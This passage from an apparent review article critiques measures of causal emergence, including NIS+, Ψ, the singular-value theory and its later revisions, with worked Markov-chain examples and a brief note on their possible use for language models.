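Ψ, a rival measure from Fernando Rosas and colleagues, detected no causal emergence in the brain scans or the flocks. It tests for information about the future that the parts carry only in combination. Yang and colleagues consider their own results more reasonable because they found emergence where they expected it, but this is weak evidence, and a negative Ψ does not show that emergence is absent. The two methods may work better together, because the practical tests in the Rosas approach need a macro feature chosen in advance, and NIS+ can supply a candidate. *Greater than the parts*, a review of the Rosas approach, acknowledges this requirement and gives resting-state brain scans as a case where the choice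 is unclear.

### The "machine observer"

Eberhardt and Lee published another criticism of causal emergence in 2022. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, more than one grouping may have the highest EI, and such a grouping may merge states that have different effects. For example, if northbound and southbound flocks land at different rates, "make the flock fly" has no single effect. The result can also depend on whether the states are grouped before or after time passes.

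Yang and colleagues reply that NIS+ must predict the detailed state accurately and that its decoder reverses its encoder, so the two orders agree. This answers the point about time fairly well, but only as far as the predictions are accurate, and the group accepts normalised errors of up to 0.3. The reply doesn't address the choice to make all macro-states equally likely.

They also propose an answer to the question of whether emergence exists in the world or only for an observer who chooses to describe it that way. On their view, a machine that maximises EI is an objective observer, and emergence occurs if the machine finds interesting patterns. Bing Yuan, Aobo Lyu of Washington University, Peng Cui of Tsinghua University and colleagues also call NIS a "machine observer" in their 2024 survey.

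Machine learning removes one source of bias, because nobody has to pick the grouping by hand. But people still choose the model's design, how much error to allow and which range of dimensions to test, so the standard may not be the only correct one, even if the model applies it consistently. The results for noisy flocks and rare gliders also depended on the data the model received.

### A theory based on singular values

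Zhang's next approach dropped the grouping. He proposed the theory and wrote most of the 2024 paper. Ruyi Tao ran experiments and made the figures, Keng Hou Leong and Mingzhe Yang designed and ran some of the other experiments, and Bing Yuan helped with the model and the writing.

The theory uses the singular values of the transition matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space in different directions. A value of zero means that it flattens one direction completely. Zhang and colleagues raise each singular value σ to a power α between 0 and 2, usually 1, and add them up:

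Γ = Σ σ^α

Γ is highest when each state leads with certainty to a different next state, so that the current state always reveals the previous one. They call this dynamical reversibility. Causal emergence is the average of σ^α over the non-zero singular values minus the average over all of them. It measures how much more reversible the system would be, on average, without its redundant parts.

Here are the results for the chain above and for two other eight-state chains, with α = 1:

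| Chain | EI (bits) | Non-zero singular values | Average over all eight | Average over non-zero | Causal emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states mix, one stays put | 0.54 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each state leads to a different one | 3 | eight values of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All states lead to the first | 0 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 2.47 |

The theory's main attraction is that researchers can tell two macro-states are enough for the first chain without trying any of the 4,140 groupings. With real data, though, singular values are seldom exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which are small enough to ignore. Zhang and colleagues call emergence "clear" when some values are exactly zero and "vague" when it depends on a chosen threshold. For example, a network of four on–off switches with 16 states had four non-zero values and a score of 0.75. After adding a little noise, they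 set the threshold at 0.2, which left four values above it and a score of 0.69.

They also tested a network of 100 nodes in five communities. Five singular values stood out, one for each community, and the score was 0.56. The group then developed an optional method for turning such results into a grouping. It adds up the long-run flows between groups, much as Zhang's earlier work tracked flows of energy and attention.

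Zhang and colleagues argue that the singular-value theory is equivalent to maximising EI, and in their examples the two generally agree. The last row of the table is an exception. In that chain, the present state makes no difference to the next one, so EI is zero however we group the states, but the singular-value theory gives it more than three times the score of the first chain. The group knew that Γ and EI differ when all the rows of the transition matrix are the same, and took this as a sign that Γ contains extra information. The difference seems more like a flaw if the aim is to measure causation.

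The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Without a grouping, the result is abstract and does not show in what sense the whole is more than its parts. The theory also requires the full transition matrix, which is hard to estimate from data and grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Revisions since 2025

Hoel has since adapted the singular-value method for his revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He found that Zhang's version approximated the results of the original theory quite precisely, but he dropped the first singular value, which is at least 1 in every Markov chain and so gives no information about causation. This fixes the problem in the table, because the chain that always ends in the first state has only one non-zero value, and removing it leaves nothing.

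Abel Jansma and Hoel later stopped looking for a single best scale and instead measured what each grouping adds to the more detailed ones below it. In one five-state system, only 5 of the 52 possible descriptions added anything. Their score is EI divided by its maximum, log₂ N, so it can rank descriptions differently from EI. For the flock, merging the flying states lowers EI but raises the score slightly, from 0.37 to 0.40. They still assume that the transition matrix is known and that all states are equally likely, so the earlier doubts about weighting remain.

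Zhang's group has also extended the mathematics to systems with continuous states. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, by Kaiwei Liu, Bing Yuan and Zhang, covers linear systems with random noise. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) extends the singular-value theory to Gaussian iterative systems.

The group's position on objectivity has changed too. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define emergence much more broadly, using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. A coarse-graining counts as emergence if it is of a permitted kind, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen property. That property need not involve causation or even change over time. In one example, they reduced a network of 450 nodes to nine communities, which made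 it denser and more tightly clustered. Coarse-graining another network of the same size made it worse on all three of their measures.

Liu and Zhang now describe emergence as dependent on the observer, because different coarse-grainings represent different perspectives. Choosing the best coarse-graining reduces this dependence only for a given property and set of constraints, and the best one may not be unique or emergent. They largely concede the point that the "machine observer" was supposed to settle. Their view is more defensible, but the definition is now so permissive that almost any useful simplification could count as emergence for the right property.

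### Large neural networks

Yuan and colleagues hope to explain new abilities in large language models. They also ask whether maximising EI could help neural networks cope with unfamiliar data, and the NIS+ preprint suggests trying this on image recognition, language understanding and machine translation.

The papers on NIS, NIS+ and singular values report no measurements of causal emergence inside a language model. The neural networks in NIS and NIS+ are small tools for studying other systems. In the epidemic test, for example, the network that learned the macro dynamics had two hidden layers of 64 units each. If someone applied these methods to a language model, a high score would show that a coarse description of its workings had more EI than a detailed one, but it would not by itself explain why the model could do something a smaller one could not.
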